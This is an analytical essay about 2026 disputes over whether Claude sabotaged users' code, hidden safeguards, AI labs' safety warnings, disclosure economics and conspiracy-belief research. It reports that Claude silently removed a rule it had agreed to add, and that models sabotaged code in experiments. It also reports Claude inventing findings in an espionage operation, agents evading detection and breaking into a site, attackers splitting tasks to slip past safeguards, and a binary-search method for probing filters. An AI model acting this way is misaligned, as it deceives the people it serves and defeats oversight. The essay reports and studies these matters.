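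On 24 November Pietro Schirano, a startup founder, wrote on X that Claude models would "try to sabotage the work at every stage" of machine learning research. As evidence, he said that Claude would admit "it was a mistake" but give no explanation. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reported that the post had nearly three million views. Schirano had built an add-on, DoNotSabotage, that hands Claude's tasks to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Gemini Neon.

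Edwin Wee Arbus, an Anthropic spokesperson, replied the next day that the company did not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time", and repeated that it had limited some skills in training. Pearl (2026) reports both posts in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’*. Arbus distinguished a weakness in the weights, which is the same for everyone, from software that interferes with selected customers. Users could not tell the two apart from Claude's work alone.

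More accusations followed on 27 November, this time with pictures. A developer known as Astropulse posted output from two image models trained on his own art. He had built one with Claude's help and trained it for 24,000 steps, and built the other with Gemini Neon and trained it for 4,000. According to MadRobot, he later wrote that Gemini had audited his other projects and found that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". Removing Claude's changes made one stage of the work 1.6 times faster.

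A bad result after six times as much training is a reason to examine the code. But two training runs built by two assistants can differ in dozens of settings, and an ordinary mistake in any of them could produce a bad result. If the code runs faster after changes are removed, that shows the changes were slowing it down. To support a charge of targeted sabotage, someone would have to give Claude the same task many times, sometimes described as AI research and sometimes as something else, and show that the code got worse only when the task was described as AI research.

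The most specific evidence came from Jake Kozloski, chief executive of the dating service Keeper. He accused Claude of adding rules that ignored members' stated skin-tone preferences, against his engineers' instructions, and of sabotaging a model that estimates IQ. *Dating App CEO Accuses Claude of Secretly Stripping Skin-Tone Preferences* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test Kozloski shared. When a member marked light skin and blue eyes as very important, the program discarded the whole entry, including eye colour. Keeper's own evaluation found that about 6.5% of members who had written preferences about looks had lost them this way. Kozloski was still gathering evidence for the IQ accusation.

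Keeper's test is decent evidence of what the code did. It suggests a clumsy rule, since nobody had a reason to delete eye colour, but it can't show where the rule came from. Anthropic might have secretly ordered it, as the accusers believed, or Claude's ordinary training might have made it wary of sorting people by race, in which case it would presumably do the same for any customer. Some users thought Claude was right to be wary of such a product, but that is a separate question from whether Claude told Keeper what it was doing.

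Arbus gave a third explanation in a long post the same day. Some of the reports looked like what Anthropic calls "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Users could ask Claude to review and remove those rules. Kozloski's account fits this fairly well. In the exchange he posted, Claude seems to agree to add the policy on race, then removes it without reporting it. If that is what happened, Anthropic may have had no part in the decision, but Keeper's members still lost their preferences without anyone being told.

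"Claude has not been trained to sabotage work," Arbus wrote. Arbus was denying an intention on Anthropic's part, which leaves open what Claude might do without such training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that included Anthropic researchers, describes frontier models sabotaging code in experimental scenarios. Those scenarios are not evidence about Keeper, but they show that a model may sabotage work even if nobody trained it to.

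Neither side produced the records that could have settled the dispute. Breunig had seen screenshots and hearsay from the accusers, but no full logs of Claude's work and no repeatable experiment. Pearl's account of Anthropic's denial mentions no logs or test results either. As Breunig points out, Claude's apologies to Schirano prove nothing, because a model will usually apologise to an angry user even when its work was good.

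Breunig had also seen Claude make changes in his own experiments without telling him. A passing remark could lead it to alter many variables in the next run. He had seen similar problems with GPT and GLM models, and even with models modified to remove their refusals, so a mechanism specific to Anthropic is a less likely cause in his case. Written instructions to change one variable at a time mostly fixed the problem. He thinks companies now train models to keep working without asking questions, so the models make many choices that users never review, and a bad choice can look like sabotage.

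The June episode made the charge easier to believe. Pearl reports that, according to Arbus, people were circulating screenshots of the old Fable 5 system card, which described safeguards that Anthropic had withdrawn more than five months earlier. In the same post, Arbus conceded that the company had secretly limited some AI research for two days in June, and called it "a mistake". Breunig thinks that the earlier decision is largely why people working at the leading edge of AI have so little trust in Anthropic. In the reports of their posts, Schirano and Kozloski base their cases on their own work with Claude, but the system card gave other people a reason to believe them.

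### Should a safeguard be visible?

In all four disputes, users' observations were more accurate than their explanations. ChatGPT did block certain names, and OpenAI did reroute messages. In Keeper's test, its program discarded preferences that members had entered. But the Rothschild theory had little evidence beyond a surname, and the evidence so far does not support the charge that Anthropic deliberately damaged customers' code. Some of Schirano's supporters may have been right that Anthropic deliberately limited Claude's performance on AI research, and wrong only in thinking the limit was secret. Breunig cites a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, and Anthropic had announced a deliberate limit two weeks before the complaint.

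The safeguards were also not completely secret. OpenAI had published a post about routing, and Anthropic had described the limits on Fable 5 in its system card. But neither company notified users when a safeguard acted. Few customers read a system card before asking for help with code, and an on-screen notice would have reached everyone whose answer had changed, whether or not they had read the earlier disclosures.

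Anthropic's developers' account defended hidden safeguards in June, explaining that visible ones "can be probed", so a company has to make them robust before release, which takes time. Suppose that one sentence in a request of 64 sentences triggers a block. An attacker who is notified of each block can submit half the request, learn which half contains the trigger, and then divide that half in the same way. Six attempts are enough to find the sentence, because 2^6 = 64, and the attacker can then reword it. Real classifiers respond to more than single sentences, but each notice still gives the attacker a little information.

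Without a notice that the safeguard has acted, an attacker has to judge from the quality of each answer. For a pipeline that trains language models, that could mean running the code for days. Anthropic argued that it could therefore aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and still release it quickly, "with very few false positives". A visible safeguard has to cover the similar wordings an attacker would try next, which some innocent requests also use. By Anthropic's argument, secrecy therefore also benefited ordinary customers, because fewer of their requests would trigger the safeguard. When the company made the limits visible, it warned that users might see more false positives.

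That is a serious argument, but it is weak on false positives. People who are visibly blocked by mistake can complain, rephrase the request or use another product, while people who get a weakened answer by mistake don't know there is anything to complain about. The lack of complaints could then be mistaken for accuracy, so the company loses one of its best ways of finding errors, and outsiders cannot check the claim that there are few.

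Silent degradation also changes how people interpret other failures. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Silent Sabotage Mode*, a post from the day of the release, a heavy user of language models describes trying Fable 5 on a machine learning project and finding it no better than Opus 4.8. The writer had planned to try again the next day in case they had been using it wrong, but then learned of the hidden limits. The disappointing result now had two possible causes, and the writer could not tell from the answers which was right.

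Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary faults spoil 10% of a researcher's requests and that a hidden safeguard weakens 3%, the rate in the example above. In 1,000 requests, the safeguard weakens 30, and ordinary faults spoil about 97 of the other 970. Nearly a quarter of the bad answers (30 of 127) are then deliberate, and a researcher who suspects the company every time is wrong about the rest. If each of the 30 carried a notice, the researcher could treat the other bad answers as ordinary faults. At Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% for users in general, only about three bad answers in a thousand would be deliberate, but people don't know which of the two rates applies to them.

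People also seem to base their explanations on what they last learned about a company. Complaints about Claude in 2026 suggest this, though experiments on secrecy and belief in conspiracies can test it properly. In April, Fortune (2026) reported anger over a decline in Claude's performance and over Anthropic's lack of candour about changes to it. Later that month, the company admitted to problems with its coding tool, and Fortune expected the admission to feed speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. By late November, after the hidden limits on Fable 5, sabotage had become the popular explanation for poor work from Claude.

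Making the fallbacks visible in June did not prevent this. Users now see a notice when a safeguard acts, but the absence of a notice reassures only those who trust the company to always show one. A notice also cannot flag a limit like the one in Fable 5.2, because training has weakened the skill everywhere and no safeguard intervenes at a particular moment. The public has only the company's description of that kind of limit. Astropulse announced that he would stop using Anthropic's models "until this is provably resolved", and Arbus's denial does not provide that proof, even if it is entirely true.

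## Why do disputes over safety claims fail to end?

Arbus's denial did not end the argument about Claude's code, because people who already distrusted Anthropic had no new reason to believe it. Companies have the same trouble when they warn that their models are dangerous. In September 2026 many people suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning the world for profit, even though such a warning looks like a statement against a company's own interest.

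### Do the companies believe their own warnings?

Early that month OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI was speeding into a scary, uncontrollable phase. Days later people at Anthropic gave stronger warnings, as reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at the two companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who stayed, publicly agreed and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Coxon and Hubinger. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. On 23 September Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic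 risk was acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public. In June, Stan (2026) had noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that each of them called for a global slowdown, released a new flagship model and filed for a stock market listing within the same fortnight. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, drew on experts, analysts and former government evaluators who thought the companies wanted public favour before the midterm elections and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, pointed out that talk of extinction also distracts from the military use of AI, which already kills people.

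Analysts who spoke to Peck (2026) for *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* thought warnings of extinction could attract investors rather than frighten them. They reasoned that if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said of the attention, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow." The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that some investors feared the talk could backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company.

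None of this requires anybody to lie. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, whether or not the speaker intends it, because a technology that could end civilisation would also seem capable of routine tasks such as answering emails.

Uljan Sharka thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are lying about safety. He runs Domyn, the company the EU picked to build a European open-source frontier model. He told VandeHei (2026), in *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*, that the technology has plateaued and that the labs train the frightening behaviour into agents that only appear autonomous. He said the talk of doom props up the labs' valuations and buys them time to build AI that lives up to the hype. He offered his years of building such systems as proof. The two companies replied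 that their fears come from private testing and from models he has never seen.

Sharka also has an interest here, since he sells a competing product. His claim of a plateau is the easiest to check, and it is wrong, since public models improved quickly through 2026. The idea that the incidents were staged also fits the facts badly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another company's site for sharing models. Earlier, rogue agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki and used it to swap tips on evading detection. Nolan reports that OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki until researchers found out, and a company staging scares for publicity would be unlikely to hide one.

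Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that leads the field might want such a slowdown for reasons unrelated to safety. But a company head who sincerely cared about safety would probably propose it too, since slowing down alone means losing customers to a less careful rival.

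The best evidence of sincerity is what people have given up. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises a discussion among TechCrunch editors in *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026). One of them, Anthony Ha, thought Coxon differed from executives who warn of danger because Coxon had sacrificed his job for his view. Amodei had worked on AI risk since 2016, before Anthropic existed, so the share sale can't explain why he began. He adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. An OpenAI spokesperson likewise told the Associated Press that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. These would be sacrifices, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much revenue a company declined, or whether it would have paused anyway.

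Staff also seem to worry when they are not speaking for the company. In late November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many employees of both companies no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely (relayed in Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified*, 2026).

The share sale did little to settle the dispute. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave 80 pages to risks, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic warns IPO investors its AI could end humanity* (2026). Securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong, so a sincere company and a cynical one would both have included a long list. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, and the shares closed their first day of trading 17% above the offer price, as Direct Message News reported in *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warning evidently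 didn't deter buyers, but these figures don't show whether it attracted any.

On this evidence, Sharka's charge of deliberate lying looks weak, and the milder charge that the warnings also serve the companies looks right. Neither charge establishes how dangerous the models are, because sincere people can be mistaken and a warning that helps sell shares can be true. The dispute has shifted to motive largely because outsiders can't examine the evidence about danger, which consists of private tests and unreleased models.

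### The espionage campaign that outsiders could not examine

A narrower dispute had taken the same course a year earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored had used Claude to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself.

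The next day the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces of an attack that defenders look for in their own systems, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files. He added that the attackers had used off-the-shelf techniques that existing tools detect. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures. Without them, she wrote, nobody could tell which tasks AI had really sped up. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes both.

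The critics had a point about the headline figure. Anthropic put the human share at 10 to 20% of the total effort but did not explain how it measured effort. In one example from the report, Claude works for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. Measured by time, the human share is between about 1% and 14%. Neither figure seems to include the work of building the software framework that ran the attack. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people had built it and that this was the hardest part of the whole system. Anthropic also treats the pace, several operations per second at the peak, as proof of autonomy. A person could not have typed each request at that pace, but this doesn't show how many of the decisions Claude made.

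Anthropic also has a reasonable case. Klein said the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have agreements with it, so some outsiders could check at least that part of its account. SC Media noted that public confirmation of such an incident takes time, because victims have to finish their own investigations and governments coordinate before they blame anyone. The report also admits that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data or claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, details that someone trying to impress readers would have left out.

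Publishing the indicators would have settled less than the people arguing about them implied. A network address can help confirm that somebody attacked a particular company, but it can't show whether Claude or a person chose the next step. Anthropic has the logs of the operators' exchanges with Claude, which would help answer that question. Until an outsider reads those logs, readers have to decide how far to believe Anthropic, and they began with different opinions of it.

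### Three listeners and one announcement

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how people's views can diverge in this way without anybody reasoning badly.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each think there is a 50% chance that a model is safe. Then the company announces that the model is safe. How much each of them should change their estimate depends on how likely they think the company was to say this if the model is safe, and how likely if it is not.

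Ada has a fairly good opinion of the company. She thinks it would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if the model were safe and 0.2 if it were not. Out of 100 such models, 50 would be safe and the company would announce 45 of them. It would also announce 10 of the 50 unsafe ones. So 45 of the 55 announcements would be true:

P(safe, given the announcement) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%

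Ben thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the company would call the model safe, whether or not it is, so the announcement leaves him at 50%. Cleo suspects that a company with a safe model often sees no need to reassure anybody, while one with a problem hurries to do so. She puts the probability of the announcement at 0.5 if the model is safe and 0.8 if it is not, so her confidence that it is safe falls to 0.25 / 0.65, or 38%.

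Ada and Cleo started with the same probability and heard the same sentence, but they are now more than 40 points apart. Another announcement would widen the gap. If both treat it as new evidence and judge it as they judged the first, Ada rises to 95% and Cleo drops to 28%.

A test can bring them together if all three accept it. Say that a safe model passes with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.05. A pass would take anyone from 50% to 95%, because their opinions of the company no longer enter the sum. It also works if they have heard the first announcement already:

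| Listener | Chance of the announcement if safe | Chance if not safe | Belief after the announcement | Belief after the announcement and the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% | 99% |
| Ben | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 95% |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 0.8 | 38% | 92% |

The test can settle the dispute only if the people involved accept it. If Cleo believed the company had picked a friendly tester, who would pass an unsafe model with probability 0.9, the result would raise her confidence only from 38% to 40%.

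The same calculation applies to warnings of danger. Sharka thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would warn the world whether or not their models were dangerous, so another warning gives him as little evidence as the announcement gave Ben. The analysts' remarks about roadshows lend his view some support. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of sincerity, because few people would give up such a job over a danger they didn't believe in. The admission that Claude invented passwords makes the espionage report a little more credible, because a company trying to exaggerate would probably have left it out.

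In principle, people could find out whose guesses about a company are right by tracking how many of its claims turned out to be true. But somebody would have to check the claims, which is the original difficulty. Instead, the public makes only occasional discoveries. Suppose the discovery of the hidden limits on Fable 5 led Ada to raise her 0.2 to 0.6. The announcement that once raised her confidence to 82% would now raise it only to 60%, even if it were entirely true.

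### Why don't safe companies just prove it?

If a test could persuade Ben and Cleo, a company with a safe model should want to publish the results. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 why firms with favorable evidence should reveal it, and why nearly all other firms should then have to reveal theirs.

Imagine five firms whose products have quality scores from 1 to 5. A firm can show its score or keep it private, but it cannot fake one. If all five keep quiet, buyers assume the average, which is 3, so the firms with 4 and 5 show their scores. Buyers now know that a silent firm has 1, 2 or 3, and they assume 2. That gives the firm with 3 a reason to show its score, after which the assumption drops to 1.5 and the firm with 2 does the same. Only the firm with 1 has nothing to gain, and buyers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this unravelling.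 If it worked for AI companies, the public could treat every missing test result as a bad one.

The theory depends on several conditions, and the condition that disclosures be hard to fake already causes trouble. Readers of a system card cannot confirm most of its numbers, and critics complain that many claims are too vague to verify. Companies also select what they publish. Amodei concedes this about Anthropic's system cards and risk reports: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). A prospectus comes closer to meeting the condition because the law punishes false statements in it, but it lists what might go wrong rather than a model's test results.

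Disclosure also has to be cheap. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when it isn't, some firms stay silent. Suppose disclosing a score costs a firm the equivalent of 1.2 points. Firms with scores of 5 and 4 still do better by disclosing. A firm with a 3 would be left with 1.8, while silence gets it 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. It therefore stays silent, the chain of disclosure stops there, and buyers can no longer tell a mediocre silent firm from the worst.

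A detailed account of a filter may help people get around it, and details of training help competitors, so AI companies do have reasons to withhold them. A company with quite good results may withhold those too for the same reasons, but a company with embarrassing results can give the same explanation. Outsiders can't check how much harm disclosure would do any better than they can check the results. Klein told CyberScoop only that the indicators were "not something that we wanted to share with the general public". Readers can take that as ordinary caution or as an excuse, depending on how trusting they are.

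Unravelling also stops if the audience does not know what evidence exists, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. If disclosure is again free but half of all firms have never measured their quality, buyers must allow for the chance that a silent firm has nothing to show. Firms with a quality of 1 or 2 can then stay silent and pass as unmeasured. When they do, buyers estimate a silent firm's quality at about 2.6, so the worst firm looks much better than it is.

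This explanation probably fits AI companies better than the argument from cost. Before researchers found the edits to the German wiki, nobody outside OpenAI could have held its silence against it, because nobody outside knew there was anything to disclose. People who wonder whether Claude writes worse code for AI researchers don't know whether Anthropic has run a controlled test of that. It would be worth knowing if Anthropic had run one and kept the result private, but if it never ran one, its silence means little. The companies' answer to Sharka, that he has not seen their private tests, has the same weakness. He learns from it that evidence exists, but not what kind or how much, so he can't tell what is missing from what they publish.

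Even without these obstacles, people may not draw the conclusion the theory predicts. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a partner or say nothing, but could not lie. The partner then guessed the number. The partner earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more for a high one. Showing the number was free, and everyone knew that the first player had one.

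Players usually showed high numbers and often hid low ones. When a number was hidden, their partners guessed too high on average. Players therefore benefited from hiding low numbers, and those who did so had judged their partners correctly. When players learned the true number after each round, their behavior came closer to what the theory predicts.

Users of AI models rarely get that kind of feedback. The laboratory partners knew at once when a number was missing, but someone reading a system card would have to notice the absence of a test that no heading mentions. Many readers are likely to be too generous about what the card omits, as the partners were. Others, after an episode like the hidden limits on Fable 5, may be too suspicious and treat every omission as evidence of wrongdoing. The experiment doesn't cover that second reaction, but the two together would explain why a company's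 silence reassures some people and alarms others.

### Disputes that full disclosure would leave open

If a company published everything it had and everyone believed it, the dispute over the espionage campaign would largely end, because people could read in the logs what Claude did and what it was told to do. Much of the dispute over Keeper's code would end too. The dispute about sincerity would shrink but might not disappear, since internal messages could easily show that executives were both worried about extinction and pleased about the share price.

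Disclosing Anthropic's internal records would not settle disputes over forecasts, because nobody could use the records to check whether a forecast is right. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Ha called the 10% a subjective probability with no calculation behind it that anyone could verify. Two people who had read all the same test results could still put the number at 1% and 30%. Events will test Amodei's fear fairly soon, but waiting is a poor way to test a forecast of extinction.

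Other people disagree about what risk is worth taking. Altman told the Security Council that the danger would be unacceptable whether it was 10%, 1% or 0.1%, as 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026). A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means, on average, eight million deaths. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who thinks mostly of such patients might accept a small risk to get cures sooner. Someone else might accept the same numbers but believe that no company may impose that risk on people who never consented to it.

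Shoker's complaint is also of this kind. She could accept everything Anthropic and OpenAI say about future models and still think the systems already killing people in wars should take priority.

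## Does secrecy lead people to conspiracy theories?

When ChatGPT would not write the name David Mayer, some people blamed the Rothschilds. It is unclear how much OpenAI's silence contributed, because anyone who already believed in a Rothschild plot would have needed little prompting. To measure the effect of secrecy, researchers have to give people the same information and vary only whether some of it seems to be missing.

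### Black boxes with nothing under them

In *Classified or Coverup?*, Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2016) did this with documents about TWA Flight 800, which exploded soon after leaving New York in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited. A rival theory holds that the US Navy accidentally hit the plane with a missile and the government covered it up.

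The researchers recruited 2,524 people through Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small online tasks. Everyone read a short, balanced account of the two explanations and was then randomly assigned to one of three groups. One group read three government documents that supported the official account. Another read the same documents with black boxes added over blank space, so that officials seemed to have removed passages. The third read recipes from an old cookbook. Everyone then rated five statements about the crash from 1 to 6, and the researchers averaged the ratings so that higher scores meant stronger belief in a conspiracy.

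Belief averaged 2.60 among people who read the recipe, 2.32 among those who saw the clean documents, and 2.52 among those who saw the black boxes. Compared with the clean documents, the boxes raised belief by about 0.2 points, or 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect.

Redactions without a stated reason might look especially suspicious, so the team repeated the experiment in 2015 with 2,515 new participants. This time a note said the government had removed material to protect aviation safety and national security. The table shows the share of each group that favoured the conspiracy on balance, meaning their average score was above the midpoint of the scale.

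| What people read | 2014, no reason given | 2015, reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 26% | 29% |
| Clean documents | 18% | 20% |
| Documents with black boxes | 24% | 24% |

In the 2014 study, unredacted documents lowered the share of believers by eight percentage points, and redacted ones lowered it by two. In the 2015 study, the drops were nine and five points. Giving a reason for the redactions may have helped in 2015, but the two studies used different people in different years, and a difference that small between them could be chance.

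In both years, the black boxes left people no more inclined to believe in a conspiracy than the recipes did. The experiment shows that redaction makes the surrounding evidence much less persuasive, not that it creates believers. On these results, a company would lose nothing by publishing a redacted safety report rather than no report, although it would persuade fewer people than it hoped.

Nyhan and colleagues had expected the redactions to mainly affect people inclined to see conspiracies, whom they identified by their agreement with statements such as "Politics is ultimately a struggle between good and evil." They found no such difference, so people without that inclination react to redactions too. But the inclination itself mattered far more than the redactions. Among the recipe readers in 2014, people with it scored 0.67 points higher than people without it, more than three times the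 effect of the redactions.

The experiment concerned a government and an old accident, and its participants were not representative of the US public. They answered minutes after reading, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Nyhan and colleagues suspect that real redactions, which hide actual text, would have a larger effect. The experiment also had no group that was told relevant documents existed but could see none of them, which is the usual position of someone wondering about a filter. In a blog post about the study, Nyhan (2016) gives the real example of the "28 pages" on alleged Saudi links that the US government withheld from an official report on the 9/11 attacks. The decision contributed to years of claims about a cover-up, though we can't tell from one case what people would have believed if the government had published the pages.

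### Reassurance, uncertainty and rumour

AI companies reassure people more often than they show them redacted documents. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested the effects of reassurance in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, with representative samples of more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Participants read either vague messages about a vaccine or clear ones that disclosed its good or bad features. Clearly disclosing bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to take it, and it lowered trust and raised belief in conspiracy theories.

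This is better evidence than the redaction study that withholding unwelcome facts can itself cause suspicion. It also points to a drawback of candour, since a company that published how often its filter fails might gain trust but lose customers.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those, or roughly a fifth of everyone surveyed, felt that key information was missing. These self-reports are weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who distrust officials for other reasons may blame their communication afterwards.

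PsyPost's *Conspiracy beliefs are higher in societies with lower freedom of speech* describes a different kind of experiment, in which people read about an imaginary country and were more likely to believe in conspiracies if it restricted free speech. PsyPost notes that participants could reasonably have expected a government that persecutes its critics to do worse things too. Across real countries, the link between free speech and conspiracy belief faded once the researchers accounted for corruption and electoral democracy.

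The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed in 1947 that the amount of rumour about a subject depends on its importance to people multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence, so there is no rumour if either is zero. By this reasoning, a hidden change to a chatbot nobody uses would start no rumours, and neither would a fully documented change to a popular one. The formula fits the disputes over ChatGPT and Claude well, but the measured effects of uncertainty on belief in conspiracy theories are modest.

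*Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies with a total of 137,406 participants. Motives related to knowledge and certainty had an average correlation of 0.14 with conspiracy belief, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in that belief (0.14² ≈ 0.02). Across all motives, effects were roughly half as strong in experiments as in surveys. Results varied so much that a new study could find a link in the opposite direction.

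The evidence that feeling powerless causes conspiracy beliefs is even weaker. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020) pooled the existing studies for *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* and found no significant effect. In six online experiments, Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020) manipulated people's sense of control but could not change their belief in conspiracy theories. People who felt less in control tended to believe more of the theories, so a survey alone would have made lack of control look like a cause.

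### How much depends on the person?

Belief in well-known conspiracy theories hardly changes over time, though it should rise and fall with events if secrecy were the main cause. In *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories*, Williams, Ling and colleagues (2024) asked 498 Australians and New Zealanders about ten theories monthly for six months during the pandemic. About 91% of the variation in scores came from differences between people, and 9% from people changing over time. On a five-point scale, a typical person's score varied by 0.16 from month to month, while people differed from one another by 0.73.

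Belief in one conspiracy theory is the best single predictor of belief in another, according to a 2018 review, *Belief in conspiracy theories*. The link holds even for theories that contradict each other. People who think Princess Diana was murdered are more likely than others to think she faked her death. Conspiracy belief is also linked to collective narcissism, a defensive pride in one's group that needs constant recognition from outsiders. Biddlestone and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found a correlation of 0.34, more than twice the figure for knowledge and certainty.

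Prior distrust has the strongest link to conspiracy belief, but researchers have had trouble showing which comes first. In *Longitudinal analysis shows possible distinct patterns of associations*, Adamus, Šrol and colleagues (2025) followed 925 people in Slovakia from 2021 to 2023. People who trusted institutions less believed far more COVID-19 conspiracy theories, with a correlation of −0.79. In one analysis, distrust predicted later conspiracy belief and conspiracy belief predicted later distrust, but this pattern did not hold when the researchers separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person. In *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024) report that a much larger study of 55,269 people in New Zealand did find effects within people, but they were small.

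These surveys mostly asked about theories that people had already had time to consider, such as a plot behind 9/11. Few people have a settled opinion about last week's model update, so secrecy may matter more in such cases. Settled opinions can also change. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a long conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by around 20%, and the effect lasted more than two months.

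The evidence suggests that secrecy has a small effect on belief in conspiracy theories, and that temperament, loyalty and long-standing distrust matter much more. Secrecy probably affects what suspicious people suspect more than it affects how many people are suspicious.

### When is suspicion reasonable?

People who are prone to suspicion can still be right. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule (2009) define a conspiracy theory as an explanation that refers to "the machinations of powerful people, who attempt to conceal their role". The 1972 theory that the White House was covering up its part in the Watergate burglary fit this definition and was true.

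Karl Popper thought that conspiracies happen but rarely succeed, because few things turn out as anyone intended. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, his few pages on the subject drew little critical discussion until Charles Pigden examined them in 1995. Pigden objected that Popper had refuted only an extreme view that few people hold, as Hagen (2022) summarises it in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*.

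In *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), the philosopher Brian Keeley concluded that there is no way to tell good conspiracy theories from bad ones without looking at the particular case. But he thought bad theories tend to become harder to believe over time. When the expected proof fails to appear, the believer has to explain why, usually by adding people to the plot.

Suppose somebody thinks a few Anthropic engineers secretly make Claude damage AI research code. If former employees never mention it, the believer concludes that they are afraid or involved. If an outside evaluator finds nothing, the believer concludes that the company deceived or bribed the evaluator. If a rival laboratory also finds nothing, although it would profit from exposing Anthropic, the believer concludes that the rival is involved too. Keeley objects that a person who keeps reasoning this way ends up distrusting nearly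 every source of knowledge, including those the theory relies on.

A secret also becomes harder to keep as the number of conspirators grows. If each person in a plot has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, a plot of ten people has an 82% chance of staying secret that year (0.98^10). For 200 people, the chance is about 2%. Real employees aren't independent, and confidentiality agreements may keep many of them quiet at once, but a theory is still less likely to be true if it needs more people to keep the secret. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) similarly argues that adding experts to the plot makes it less likely. It adds that only theories about very far-reaching conspiracies require such wide distrust. A claim that one company hid one setting requires hardly any, so Keeley's argument gives little reason to reject it. Anthropic did hide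 the effect of such a setting from users for two days in June 2026.

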